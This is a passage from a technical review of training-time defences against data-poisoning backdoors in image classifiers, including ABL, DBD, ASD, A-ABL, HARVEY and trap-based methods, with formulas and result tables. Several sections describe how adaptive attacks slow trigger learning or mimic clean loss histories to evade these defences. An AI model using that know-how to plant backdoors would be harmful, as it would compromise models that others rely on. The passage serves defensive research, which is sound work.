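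If 5,000 images in the dataset are poisoned, isolating 500 of them leaves 4,500 in $\widehat{D}_c$, where training continues to reinforce the backdoor. Unlearning can outweigh this because the formula averages the loss over each set separately. The 4,500 images are 9% of the 49,500 in $\widehat{D}_c$, so they have 9% of the weight in the first average, while the 500 isolated images have all of the weight in the second. If the losses on all the poisoned images respond equally to a change in the parameters, the gradient from the isolated images is eleven times as large as the opposing gradient from the other 4,500. The clean images do little to counter the unlearning because they don't contain the trigger. Since all the poisoned images share the trigger, what the network unlearns from 500 of them carries over to the rest.

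Discarding the 500 images leaves a dataset that is still about 9% poisoned. When Li and colleagues trained a new network on it, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100%, compared with 3.0% for ABL. Discarding requires the defender to find nearly all the poisoned images, whereas unlearning requires only a small sample with few clean images in it.

Finding nearly all of the poisoned data by loss alone is difficult. Li and colleagues plotted average loss curves, but some individual poisoned images keep a high loss. They note that the Trojan and Dynamic attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, found that the ASR rose noticeably when fewer than five poisoned images ended up in the set they treated as clean. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023)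 reports that ABL's isolation wrongly flagged 1.07% of the clean images and, on average, caught 9.3 percentage points less of the poison than the paper's own method.

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, tested the discarding approach more widely. They had found ABL's unlearning unstable, so they instead removed the 15% of images with the lowest loss and trained a new network on the rest. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, tested one at a time, the average ASR was 81.3%, slightly higher than the 79.2% without a defence. On traffic signs, it fell from 74.4% to 45.5%. These numbers don't measure how well ABL's own unlearning works.

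The unlearning step can also repair a network that has already been trained. Li and colleagues used Neural Cleanse and 500 clean images to reconstruct a trigger, then made the network unlearn the images carrying it. This cut the ASR to between 0.1% and 5.3% for four attacks, and clean accuracy fell by less than four percentage points in each case.

### Results in 2021

The main tests used ten attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. Four of them manipulate the network's latent representations: feature collision, a style-based attack called DFST, Latent Backdoor, and Composite, which builds its trigger from ordinary image features. Li and colleagues compared ABL with three methods for repairing trained networks. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) did best of those three.

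| Attack | ASR with NAD | ASR with ABL | Clean accuracy with ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.6% | 3.0% | 86.1% |
| Trojan | 18.2% | 3.8% | 87.5% |
| Blend | 4.6% | 16.2% | 84.1% |
| Dynamic | 22.5% | 18.5% | 85.3% |
| SIG | 1.9% | 0.1% | 88.3% |
| CL | 16.1% | 0% | 89.0% |
| Feature collision | 58.7% | 0.1% | 82.4% |
| DFST | 35.2% | 5.3% | 79.8% |
| Latent Backdoor | 10.2% | 0.1% | 80.5% |
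| Composite | 33.1% | 29.8% | 84.7% |
| Average | 20.40% | 7.69% | 84.76% |

NAD's average clean accuracy was 80.37%, more than four points lower than ABL's. ABL also had a lower average ASR on traffic signs (7.3% against 19.2%) and on the ImageNet subset (6.0% against 13.4%). However, NAD needs a backdoored network and a clean set, which here was 5% of the size of the training data, whereas ABL needs the training data but no clean set.

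ABL's average clean accuracy was higher than the undefended networks' 83.55%, probably partly because Li and colleagues used data augmentation during ABL's 60 epochs of ordinary training but not for the undefended networks. Augmentation also weakens backdoors, so it may have contributed to ABL's lower attack success rate.

ABL was least effective against Blend, Dynamic and Composite attacks. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is difficult because its overlay mixes with the background and could pass for part of a clean photograph. They say the same of SIG, yet ABL reduced SIG's success rate on CIFAR-10 to almost nothing. Learning speed doesn't explain the pattern either, since the loss on Blend and Dynamic images was close to zero after two epochs, while the loss on SIG images fell more slowly.

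The labels may partly explain this. SIG is a clean-label attack, so the network can largely fit the poisoned images that remain in $\widehat{D}_c$ without relying on the trigger. Blend uses false labels, and the network needs the trigger to fit them. But BadNets also uses false labels, and ABL defended well against it, so the labels can't be the whole explanation.

Jiang and colleagues, who include two of ABL's inventors, later retested it against nine of the ten attacks, using a larger network. The average attack success rate was 8.6%, and ABL again did worst against Blend, Dynamic and Composite. The original results seem repeatable for attacks of that period at the same high poisoning rate. However, they are poor predictors of how ABL performs against newer attacks, and the 2021 comparison does not cover the active defences developed later.

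### Very high poisoning rates

Li and colleagues also raised the poisoning rate to 50% and 70% while still isolating only 1% of the images. The last column gives clean accuracy without a defence, then with ABL.

| Attack | ASR, 10% poison | ASR, 50% poison | ASR, 70% poison | Clean accuracy, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 75.3% / 70.5% |
| Trojan | 3.8% | 16.1% | 29.3% | 70.4% / 68.6% |
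| Blend | 16.2% | 27.3% | 62.3% | 69.5% / 64.2% |
| Dynamic | 18.5% | 25.7% | 69.4% | 66.2% / 61.3% |

At a 50% poisoning rate, about half of the images left in $\widehat{D}_c$ are poisoned, so by the same calculation as before, the pressure to unlearn the backdoor is only twice the pressure to keep it. At 70% it is 1.4 times, and ABL fails against Blend and Dynamic, though not against BadNets. Li and colleagues reasonably reply that nobody should train on a dataset that is 70% poisoned.

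These tests make unlearning hard but isolation easy, because the network learns a backdoor faster when more of the data is poisoned. A real attacker is more likely to poison very little of the data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, ABL still did well against six attacks, with attack success rates between 0% and 13.4%, but these results do not carry over to lower rates.

### When the poison isn't learnt first

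In 2022, *Narcissus* tested ABL against its own clean-label attack, with 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. ABL isolated 500 images, but none were poisoned; 497 came from classes other than the target, and the other three were clean images of the target class. The poisoned images had a similar loss to clean ones, so ABL could not identify them by ranking losses, and the attack still succeeded 98.5% of the time after unlearning.

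With 250 poisoned images, ABL isolated only three of them, and the ASR stayed at 100%. Clean accuracy fell from 89.4% to 75.3% during unlearning because the network was unlearning mostly correct labels.

Part of the problem is the fixed isolation rate. With 25 poisoned images in the dataset, even a perfect ranking would leave 475 clean images among the 500 isolated. The defender could isolate fewer images, but would have to guess how many, and isolating fewer would not help if the poisoned images aren't at the top of the ranking.

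An attacker can also change the order of learning by leaving correct labels on some triggered images, a technique called laundry. Guo, Pintor and colleagues found that the network then fits the clean images first. They conclude that ABL's premise holds for strong backdoors, with large triggers and high poisoning rates, but is unreliable for weak ones.

Alex and colleagues plotted the loss for seven attacks, most of them at a 1% poisoning rate, and found that the network learnt some faster than the clean images and others more slowly. A faint overlay of random noise was harder to learn than clean images at a low poisoning rate and easier at a high one. *BackdoorBench* confirms that the loss usually falls faster on poisoned data than on clean data, but it reports exceptions even for BadNets, where the loss on poisoned data fell more slowly and the backdoor still had a high success rate after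 training. These exceptions count against the claim that a successful trigger has to be easy to learn early.

Alex and colleagues responded with a filter called BaDLoss, which flags any example with an unusual loss history, whether the loss falls quickly or slowly. The defender records the loss of every training example over 30 epochs and compares each history with those of 250 trusted clean images. The defender then discards the 40% of examples whose histories differ most from the clean ones and trains a new network on the rest. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) for single attacks to 4.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.1%. On traffic signs, the ASR was still 32.7%.

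They also put all seven attacks into CIFAR-10 at once, each with a different target class, poisoning about 8% of the images in total. Discarding the 15% of images with the lowest loss stopped *Narcissus* almost completely and largely stopped an attack that hides its trigger in an image's frequencies. The other five still succeeded between 63% and nearly 100% of the time. Nearly twice as many images were discarded as had been poisoned, so these five backdoors must have survived because many of their poisoned images did not have low losses.

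### Natural features and the choice of settings

Jiang and colleagues note that some clean images are also easy to learn, with a steep early drop in loss much like that of poisoned images. If the dataset contains no poison at all, ABL still isolates 1% of the images and trains the network to get them wrong. In Li and colleagues' tests on clean data, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 1.5 on the other two datasets. In the *Narcissus* experiments, which used the same network design, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 fell more, from 89.4% before unlearning to 85.5% after.

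Those averages could hide greater damage to one kind of image. If the 500 easiest pictures were mostly airplanes against a plain blue sky, the network would unlearn a legitimate connection between airplanes and blue sky. The loss alone can't show whether an attacker put a feature in the dataset, so ABL has the same problem that Khaddaj and colleagues raised about filters.

The defender must also choose the threshold and the epoch at which to isolate the images. If the threshold is too low, the clean losses fall along with the poisoned ones, and if it is too high, it interferes with learning the real task. In the BadNets tests, all the isolated images were poisoned at thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but training became less stable at 1.5.

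The isolation epoch made little difference for most attacks. Li and colleagues tried epochs 10, 20, 30 and 40 against four attacks, and the success rate of BadNets stayed between 1.1% and 4.1%. The Dynamic attack was more sensitive, with success rates of 25.3% at epoch 10 and 18.5% at epoch 20. ABL therefore doesn't need careful tuning against strong attacks at a 10% poisoning rate. This is less reassuring for weaker attacks, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate and so has no direct way to find better settings.

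### Attacks designed to close the gap

An attacker who knows about ABL would try to keep the loss on the poisoned images above the threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledged this in 2021 but left such attacks to future work, because they knew of no way to carry one out without controlling the training.

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) describes an attack designed to make the losses of poisoned and clean images fall at more similar speeds. The attacker first trains a network on clean data, then adjusts the trigger in 200 small steps so that this network's loss gives poisoned images a weaker training signal and clean images a stronger one. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on an undefended network but only 1.4% against the paper's own defence, ASD, which, like ABL, separates examples by how far their loss falls. This is encouraging for the general approach,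 but ASD has ten trusted clean images per class to guide it and ABL has none. The attacker also tuned the trigger on a fully trained clean network, which may not predict well how a new network will learn it.

The attack in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) targets the speed of learning more directly. It optimises a separate trigger pattern for each poisoned image so that the network takes longer to fit the poison. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached an ASR of 99.99%, and the network's clean accuracy was 88.2%. If the optimisation slowed learning as intended, an attacker can make the network learn the trigger late and still achieve a high ASR.

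Alex and colleagues expect that attackers could also defeat BaDLoss by making the poison's whole loss history match that of clean images. Attackers could do this by choosing the trigger and poisoning rate carefully, or by penalising unusual losses when they optimise the poisoned images. Laundry requires much less work because the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network, but it also weakens the backdoor.

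## How do defences that split the data during training work?

ABL isolates its 500 suspect images after 20 epochs and never revises the choice. If some of them are clean, the network unlearns correct labels. Several later defences divide the whole dataset instead, and most correct the division as training goes on.

### Two pools

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, the paper that introduced ASD, sets out a scheme that covers several of these defences. The defender keeps a clean pool $D_C$, whose labels they trust, and a polluted pool $D_P$, which holds the suspected poison and any clean images not yet cleared. Training minimises

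$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D_C}\ell_s(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\sum_{x\in D_P}\ell_u(x;\theta).$$

The first sum is the usual loss on labelled images. The second uses the images in the polluted pool without their labels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums. This is semi-supervised learning. In MixMatch, a common semi-supervised method, the network guesses a label for each unlabelled image by averaging its predictions over several altered copies, then trains on the guess.

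In a dirty-label attack, the false label connects the trigger to the target class. Without that label, a network that has no backdoor will probably still classify a picture of a cat with a chequered square in the corner as "cat". The defender loses little by putting a clean image in the polluted pool. Leaving a poisoned image in the clean pool does more harm, because the image keeps its false label.

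In ABL, a simple case of the scheme, the defender fills the polluted pool once and then makes the model unlearn it. The other defences differ mainly in how they fill and revise the pools.

### Decoupling-Based Defence

In Decoupling-Based Defence (DBD), which Huang, Li and colleagues proposed in 2022, the defender puts off using the labels for as long as possible. There are four steps:

1. Train every layer except the last for 1,000 epochs on the images alone. The network sees two altered versions of each image, such as two different crops, and learns to give them similar latent representations.
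2. Train the last layer on the labels for 10 epochs.
3. Put the half of the images with the lowest loss in the clean pool and the other half in the polluted pool.
4. Train the whole network on both pools by semi-supervised learning, updating the pools along the way.

Chen, Wu and Wang explain the reasoning in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*. Training without labels gives similar representations to images that look alike, so the poisoned images shouldn't cluster together. A cat image with a trigger square, labelled "airplane", stays near the other cat images. The last layer learns to classify that region as "cat", so the poisoned image's loss on its "airplane" label stays high. Poisoned images should therefore have the highest loss in DBD, unlike in ABL, where they have the lowest.

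Chen, Wu and Wang also tested a shortened version of the defence, which learns features without labels and then fits an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 2.6% for BadNets and 5.2% for Trojan, but at least 99% for SIG and for two overlays. Training without labels evidently keeps a small patch from dominating the representation, but not a pattern that covers the whole image. Cropping may explain the difference, since a crop often cuts off a corner patch but always contains some of an overlay.

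Published results for DBD vary so much that a defender could hardly rely on it. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, DBD brought the ASR below 1% for five of six attacks on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, but failed completely against IAB. At 10% poisoning, Chen and colleagues found an ASR between 75% and 100% for all seven attacks they tried. The poisoning rate can't fully explain the disagreement. For the clean-label attack CL on CIFAR-10, *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) reports an ASR of 1.5% with DBD, while *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) reports 100%, even though both used the same type of network and poisoned the same share of the target class.

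The second step is probably a weak point, because the last layer trains on the labels of the entire poisoned dataset and can learn the backdoor, which leads to a bad split. In the 2025 tests with Blend, 11.6% of the images that DBD judged clean were poisoned, compared with 10% of the original dataset, so a random split would have done slightly better.

DBD is also slow. In the ASD paper's tests on CIFAR-10, it took 12.7 hours, including more than eight for the first step, while ABL took 53 minutes.

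Chen, Wu and Wang's own defence, D-ST, sorts the images before it learns the features. The defender briefly trains an ordinary network and measures how far each image's latent representation $f(x)$ moves when a transformation $\tau$ rotates and distorts the image:

$$\Delta(x)=\lVert f(x)-f(\tau(x))\rVert^2.$$

Poisoned images tend to move further because their representations depend heavily on the trigger, which the transformation disturbs. The defender treats the 20% of images that move least as clean, the 5% that move most as poisoned, and the rest as uncertain. The clean group's labels can then help the model learn the features. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 1.2% with D-ST and 96.4% with DBD.

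### ASD and the hard clean examples

ASD starts with ten trusted images per class in the clean pool and the entire suspect dataset in the polluted pool. It trains the network with semi-supervised learning throughout and expands the clean pool in three stages.

For the first 60 epochs, the defender adds the ten lowest-loss images from each class to the pool every five epochs. Equal numbers matter while the pool is small, because training on too many cats and no trucks would give a useless network. By the end of this stage, the pool has only about 130 images per class. Growing it faster can let in many poisoned images, which made the defence fail in the paper's experiments, especially against WaNet and CL.

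For the next 30 epochs, the clean pool contains the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class. Without a per-class quota, the defender doesn't have to take doubtful images from the target class. Poisoned images have a high loss for much the same reason as in DBD, since the network has trained only on the labels of trusted and cleared images.

But some clean images also have a high loss, such as an airplane photographed from a strange angle. If the defender never admits these to the clean pool, clean accuracy reaches only about 80%. ASD separates them from the poison in the last 30 epochs with what the paper calls a meta-split. The defender copies the network's parameters $\theta$ and trains the copy for one epoch on the whole poisoned dataset, with all its labels, by steps of the form

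$$\theta'\leftarrow\theta'-\beta\,\nabla_{\theta'}\,\ell\big(f_{\theta'}(x),y\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the learning rate. Each image then gets the score

$$r(x)=\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)-\ell\big(f_{\theta'}(x),y\big),$$

which is how much its loss fell. The copy learns the trigger almost at once, so a poisoned cat's loss might drop from 8 to 0.1, for a score of 7.9. The strange airplane remains hard, and its loss might drop only from 7 to 6, for a score of 1. The defender moves the images with the lowest scores into the clean pool and throws the copy away. This uses the same early learning of the backdoor that ABL relies on, but only in a network that nobody will deploy.

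The table gives averages over six attacks, mostly at 5% poisoning. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Dataset | No defence | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% / 99.4% | 88.7% / 2.1% | 91.5% / 17.0% | 93.3% / 1.1% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% / 99.9% | 95.9% / 0.6% | 90.8% / 33.4% | 97.0% / 0.1% |
| 30 ImageNet classes | 80.0% / 90.1% | 80.2% / 0.5% | 82.0% / 18.4% | 82.7% / 0.3% |

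ABL's results are better than a real defender could expect, because its settings were tuned separately for each attack. ASD took 2.8 hours on CIFAR-10, about three times as long as ABL but much less time than DBD. Using the meta-split in DBD's last step cut that step from 190 epochs to 25 and still gave a clean accuracy of about 91% and an ASR of about 4%.

ASD depends on its 100 trusted images, but it still works if a few of them are poisoned. With one to three poisoned images, the ASR stayed below 5% for all four attacks tested. With four, it rose to 99.9% for Blend and 98.9% for CL, though BadNets and WaNet still failed.

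ASD's trusted images don't have to come from the suspect source. The experimenters took 100 labelled images from ImageNet, added the CIFAR-10 images without labels, and trained on both for ten epochs. They then froze the inner layers and fitted the last one to the poisoned CIFAR-10 labels for a single epoch. The resulting classifier was only about 52% accurate, but starting from it, ASD reached an accuracy of 92% to 93% with an ASR of at most 3.5%.

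*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* describes a related method that starts from the images with the most extreme losses and re-sorts the dataset over eight rounds. The paper reports that on CIFAR-10 the method caught 99.95% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones.

### A rough split followed by adversarial training

In their 2024 paper, Zhao and Wressnegger call the search for a perfect separation "a lost battle", because attackers keep making triggers that are harder to tell from ordinary features. Their defence, A-ABL, needs no trusted images. It removes only the poison that is easy to find and handles the rest through the final training.

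Both steps use adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to make a network misclassify it. The defender first trains an ordinary network on the poisoned data for 20 epochs. They then try to change its prediction for every training image by repeating the step

$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

five times, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The step moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. No pixel may end up more than 2/255 from its original value, which is two of the 256 brightness levels in a normal image file.

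The perturbation flips the prediction for most clean images, because ordinary networks are fragile. It doesn't flip the prediction for a cat with a bright patch, because the network links the patch too strongly to "airplane". After the perturbation, the losses form a low group and a high group. The defender sets the threshold that maximises the variance between the two groups and discards the low group.

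Faint triggers escape this filter because a perturbation disrupts them as easily as it disrupts the features of a real airplane. The defender therefore trains a new network adversarially on the remaining data $D_{\mathrm{vul}}$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\mathrm{vul}}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 8/255}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

For each image, the inner part of adversarial training searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that does the most damage while changing no pixel by more than 8/255, and the outer part trains the network to give the right label despite it. Because the perturbation can disrupt a faint overlay or slight warp in every training image, neither remains a reliable clue to the label. A patch, however, can change a pixel by up to 255 levels, so a shift of eight leaves it recognisable, and adversarial training on its own lets the network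 learn it as a dependable feature.

The next table shows what each step contributes on CIFAR-10. The SSBA attack hides a different, barely visible pattern in each image. The last three columns give the ASR.

| Attack | Poison in the data after the split | Split, then ordinary training | Adversarial training alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.13% | 4.5% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Trojan | 0.06% | 1.6% | 100% | 1.4% |
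| CL | 0% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| IAB | 0.32% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 6.9% |
| Blend | 10.0% | 100% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| SSBA | 10.5% | 100% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| WaNet | 11.5% | 98.6% | 3.6% | 3.3% |

Against BadNets, Trojan and CL, nearly all of the protection comes from the split. Against Blend, SSBA and WaNet, the split doesn't help, and for two of them it slightly raises the share of poison, but adversarial training prevents the backdoor. Stopping IAB requires both. The split leaves about 130 of its poisoned images, which are enough to plant the backdoor in ordinary training. Adversarial training fails when all of the poison is present, but works when only those 130 images remain. Zhao and Wressnegger found more generally that adversarial training can suppress even strong triggers if they are rare enough.

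A-ABL lowers clean accuracy. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 it reached 83.8%, about ten points below an ordinary network, and on TinyImageNet it reached 41.3% instead of about 58%. Adversarial training causes most of this loss, since it gives nearly the same figures on its own. It also makes the network more robust, so that about 47% of CIFAR-10 test images are classified correctly even under adversarial perturbations of 8/255. A defender who wants that robustness anyway loses little more accuracy by adding the backdoor protection, but for anyone else a ten-point drop is large. The method also works less well when much of the data is altered. With WaNet at 20% poisoning, where the attacker warps a further 40% of the images but leaves their labels correct, clean accuracy fell to 72.2% and the ASR was 14.3%.

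### HARVEY: learning the backdoor on purpose

A year later, Zhao and Wressnegger returned to precise separation with a defence called HARVEY. They argue that DBD and D-ST go wrong by trying to recognise clean images, which requires a network that has learnt the real task. The backdoor is simpler to learn, so a network that has learnt little else should identify poisoned images more reliably. Confusion training rests on a similar idea but, unlike HARVEY, needs trusted images to disrupt the real task.

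The defender scores images by their reverse cross-entropy. If $p$ is the probability that a network gives to an image's label, this loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{RCE}}=C\,(1-p),$$

where $C$ is a constant. It runs from 0 to $C$, whereas ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit.

First, the defender trains an ordinary network on all the data for 20 epochs. The defender then treats the half of the images with the lowest loss as suspect and presumes the other half is clean. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and all of them fall in the suspect half, 20% of that half is poisoned, twice the original rate.

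The defender then discards this network and starts a new one, the reference model, which goes through 20 rounds of the following steps:

1. Train for ten epochs on the suspects, using ABL's sign rule with a threshold of 0.01.
2. Unlearn the images presumed clean for one epoch, by minimising

$$-\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\mathrm{clean}}}\mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(x)=y\big]\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big).$$

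3. Score the whole dataset again, flag every image with a loss below $C/2$, and presume the others clean.
4. Take the half of the flagged images with the lowest loss as the suspects for the next round, adding a few images from any class that has almost disappeared.

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ limits unlearning to images that the network still classifies correctly, and $\lambda=0.01$ keeps training stable. Each round makes the reference model better at recognising the trigger and worse at everything else, so the next set of suspected images contains a higher share of poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10 with Blend, the split stabilised after about ten rounds.

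By then the reference model also gives a low loss to most real airplanes, probably because nearly all its training images have the label "airplane". Discarding every flagged image would leave the final network with few airplanes to learn from. The reference model from the first round doesn't yet have this bias, so the defender runs the flagged images through it and returns those with a high loss to the clean set. Finally, the defender trains a new network on the clean set for 100 epochs in the ordinary way and discards the rest of the data.

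Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY with other defences that need no trusted images. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 10% for most attacks. The last row gives clean accuracy averaged over the six attacks, which was 93.8% for undefended networks.

| Attack | ABL | DBD | D-ST | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Trojan | 1.2% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
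| Blend | 6.6% | 99.9% | 55.5% | 0.6% |
| CL | 0.8% | 100% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| IAB | 6.3% | 83.2% | 22.0% | 0.8% |
| WaNet | 55.8% | 15.3% | 99.7% | 1.2% |
| Clean accuracy | 88.6% | 91.8% | 92.5% | 93.5% |

HARVEY is the only one of the four defences that stops every attack, though others do better against some. The same is true on TinyImageNet, where HARVEY's highest ASR was 0.5%. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, ABL also stopped all six attacks, but its highest ASR was 10.3%, compared with 1.8% for HARVEY. ABL's average clean accuracy was 82.8%, about six percentage points below HARVEY's. On unpoisoned data, HARVEY reduced accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points.

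HARVEY separates poisoned from clean images less precisely than one would expect from its final scores. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, it caught at least 98.5% of the poisoned images, but between 25% and 44% of the images it discarded were clean. For BadNets, it discarded about 4,000 clean images, or 9% of all the clean images. CIFAR-10 has enough similar pictures that this loss hardly matters, but it might matter more on a dataset with few examples of some classes. The effect of the loss also grows with the poisoning rate. At 20%, clean accuracy fell to about 90% for Blend and WaNet.

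HARVEY is sensitive to its settings. Raising the threshold in the sign rule from 0.01 to 0.02 made it missort IAB and WaNet images, and raising $\lambda$ to 0.015 or more either lowered accuracy or spoiled the split. Unlearning is also essential. Without it, clean accuracy under WaNet dropped from 93.6% to 80.9%, and the ASR rose from 1.2% to 8.1%.

Zhao and Wressnegger are less convincing when they credit much of the success to reverse cross-entropy. Their evidence is that using ordinary cross-entropy instead lowered clean accuracy under WaNet to 84.1%. But both losses depend only on $p$ and rank the images in the same order, so the two versions differ only in the cut-off. A reverse cross-entropy of $C/2$ corresponds to a probability of 50%, whereas the threshold of 5.0 that they used for ordinary cross-entropy corresponds to 0.7%, so it flags any image whose label gets even a small probability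 from the reference model. Reverse cross-entropy does have a practical advantage, because its midpoint is an obvious cut-off.

HARVEY also depends on its first split. The poison has to be over-represented among the low-loss images, or the reference model will unlearn the trigger along with the real task. The same researchers found in 2024 that the gap in loss between poisoned and clean BadNets images was clear at 10% poisoning but disappeared at 1%. They report that HARVEY still works at rates below 10%, which is plausible because the poison only has to be in the lower half of the losses, whereas ABL needs it at the very bottom. But the six attacks they tested don't include Adap-Blend or *Narcissus*, whose poisoned images had losses similar to those of clean ones.

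In the paper's adaptive attack, the attacker instead replaces some of the clean images with copies of a single picture, hoping that the reference model will learn this picture rather than the trigger. The ASR stayed at or below 2.6%, and clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, partly because the dataset was less varied. An attack designed to make the poison slow to learn would test HARVEY's premise more directly.

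In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already proposed using a strengthened backdoored network to sort a dataset without any trusted data. Their method uses perturbations to pick out a few clean images, which the network then unlearns.

### What the methods require

| Defence | Trusted clean images | Size of the split | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | None | Fixed, 1% isolated | One |
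| DBD | None | Fixed, half and half | One network, trained in three phases |
| D-ST | None | Fixed, 20% clean and 5% poisoned | A short run to sort the data, then a final one in two phases |
| ASD | Ten per class | Set by a schedule | One, plus temporary copies in the last stage |
| A-ABL | None | Adaptive | Two, the second adversarial |
| HARVEY | None | Adaptive | Three, one of them in 20 rounds |

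DBD keeps changing which images are in each pool but not how many, so the ASD paper is right to describe the pools as adaptive, and Zhao and Wressnegger are right to describe the split as fixed. Fixing the pool sizes means guessing the poisoning rate. When DBD puts half of a dataset with 10% poison in the polluted pool, at least four fifths of that pool is clean.

The number of training runs is a poor guide to how long a defence takes. On CIFAR-10, HARVEY took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training, 0.56 for ABL, 1.76 for D-ST and 19.25 for DBD. HARVEY trains its reference model on small subsets, so 20 rounds take about as long as the final run. Zhao and Wressnegger write that HARVEY is slightly faster than ABL, but it was slower in their own measurements.

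HARVEY and A-ABL both end by training a new network on the images they keep, as passive defences do. The owner could probably reuse the images that HARVEY keeps for another network, since at most 0.2% of them were poisoned in the CIFAR-10 tests. The data that A-ABL keeps may still be 10% poisoned, so anyone who reuses it would have to train adversarially again.

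## Can training keep a backdoor out without sorting the examples?

Every defence that splits the dataset fails if enough poisoned images remain in the portion it treats as clean. A defender can instead train on all the images and control where in the network the backdoor forms. If it forms in a part the classifier can do without, the defender can remove that part.

### A trap in the last layers

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, divide a classifier into a stem, which contains most of the layers, and a small classification head. During training on the poisoned data, a temporary third part, the reconstruction head, tries to rebuild each image from the stem's output. Write $f_s$ for the stem, $f_c$ for the classification head and $\hat{x}$ for the rebuilt image. Training minimises

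$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\ell\big(f_c(f_s(x)),y\big)+\lambda_1\big(\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert_2+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat{x})\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second measures the error in the rebuilt image. The third, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages grainy images.

A stem trained only to classify could discard everything in a poisoned cat image except the chequered square, because the square is enough to predict "airplane". A stem that must also support reconstruction has to keep information about both the cat and the square. It probably still encodes the trigger, but the link from the square to "airplane" can form in the head.

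The defender then discards both heads, freezes the stem and trains a new classification head on trusted clean images. These images don't contain the trigger, so nothing in the new head's training data links it to any class.

Neither stage works alone. Against an attack with an invisible pattern as its trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.99% after replacing the head without reconstruction, 99.96% after reconstruction without replacing the head, and 0.7% after both.

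The size of the head also matters. Wang and colleagues' standard head on CIFAR-10 had three layers. When they reduced it to one, the ASR stayed above 96% for all four attacks they tried, presumably because the head was too small to hold the backdoor. With five layers, the ASR was at most 13.8%, but clean accuracy fell to 77% or less because the few trusted images weren't enough to train a head that large.

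Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, the method reduced the average ASR from 98.0% to 4.8% and the average clean accuracy from 88.5% to 82.9%. On unpoisoned data, it lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 83.9%. These results required 2,500 trusted images. With only 250, the ASR for the invisible pattern was still 0.8%, but clean accuracy dropped to 72.0%.

An attacker who knows about the trap would try to plant the backdoor in the stem. Wang and colleagues tested this with Latent Backdoor, which targets a network's inner layers. In one version, the ASR was 90.6% when they only replaced the head and 4.6% when they also used reconstruction. But Latent Backdoor was designed to survive transfer to a new task, so a trigger optimised against the reconstruction step would be a harder test.

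### A decoy branch beside the network

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* describes a trap outside the classifier that the defender can remove without retraining. The method, Trapping and Removing, needs no trusted images. The defender adds a shallow branch from the input to the final classification layer, which the branch shares with the main network. The branch has one block for each time the main network halves the image's resolution, so a small network gets two blocks and the larger ResNet-18 gets three. Each block contains a convolution and an attention map that emphasises some positions in the image over others.

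The shortcut learns the trigger first because a shallow branch can easily fit a simple, repeated pattern. At the start of training, the gradients of the loss with respect to the two branches' outputs were about equal in size. Within six epochs, the shortcut's gradient was more than 20 times as large as the main network's for BadNets images and more than 1,000 times as large for SIG images, while the ratio for clean images stayed close to 1. Once the shortcut fits the poisoned images, the main network has little loss left to reduce on them.

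This head start doesn't last. In ordinary joint training, the main network eventually learns the backdoor too, with an average ASR of 90.8% over five attacks. After the first epoch, the defender therefore adds four terms to the loss:

- One pushes the two branches towards different latent representations of the same image.
- Another pushes them towards different predictions.
- A third pushes each branch away from the other's average representation, in the previous epoch, of images with the same label.
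- The last pulls the shortcut towards its own earlier averages, so that it keeps hold of the backdoor.

Leaving out any one of these terms raised the ASR for WaNet from 1.3% to more than 82%.

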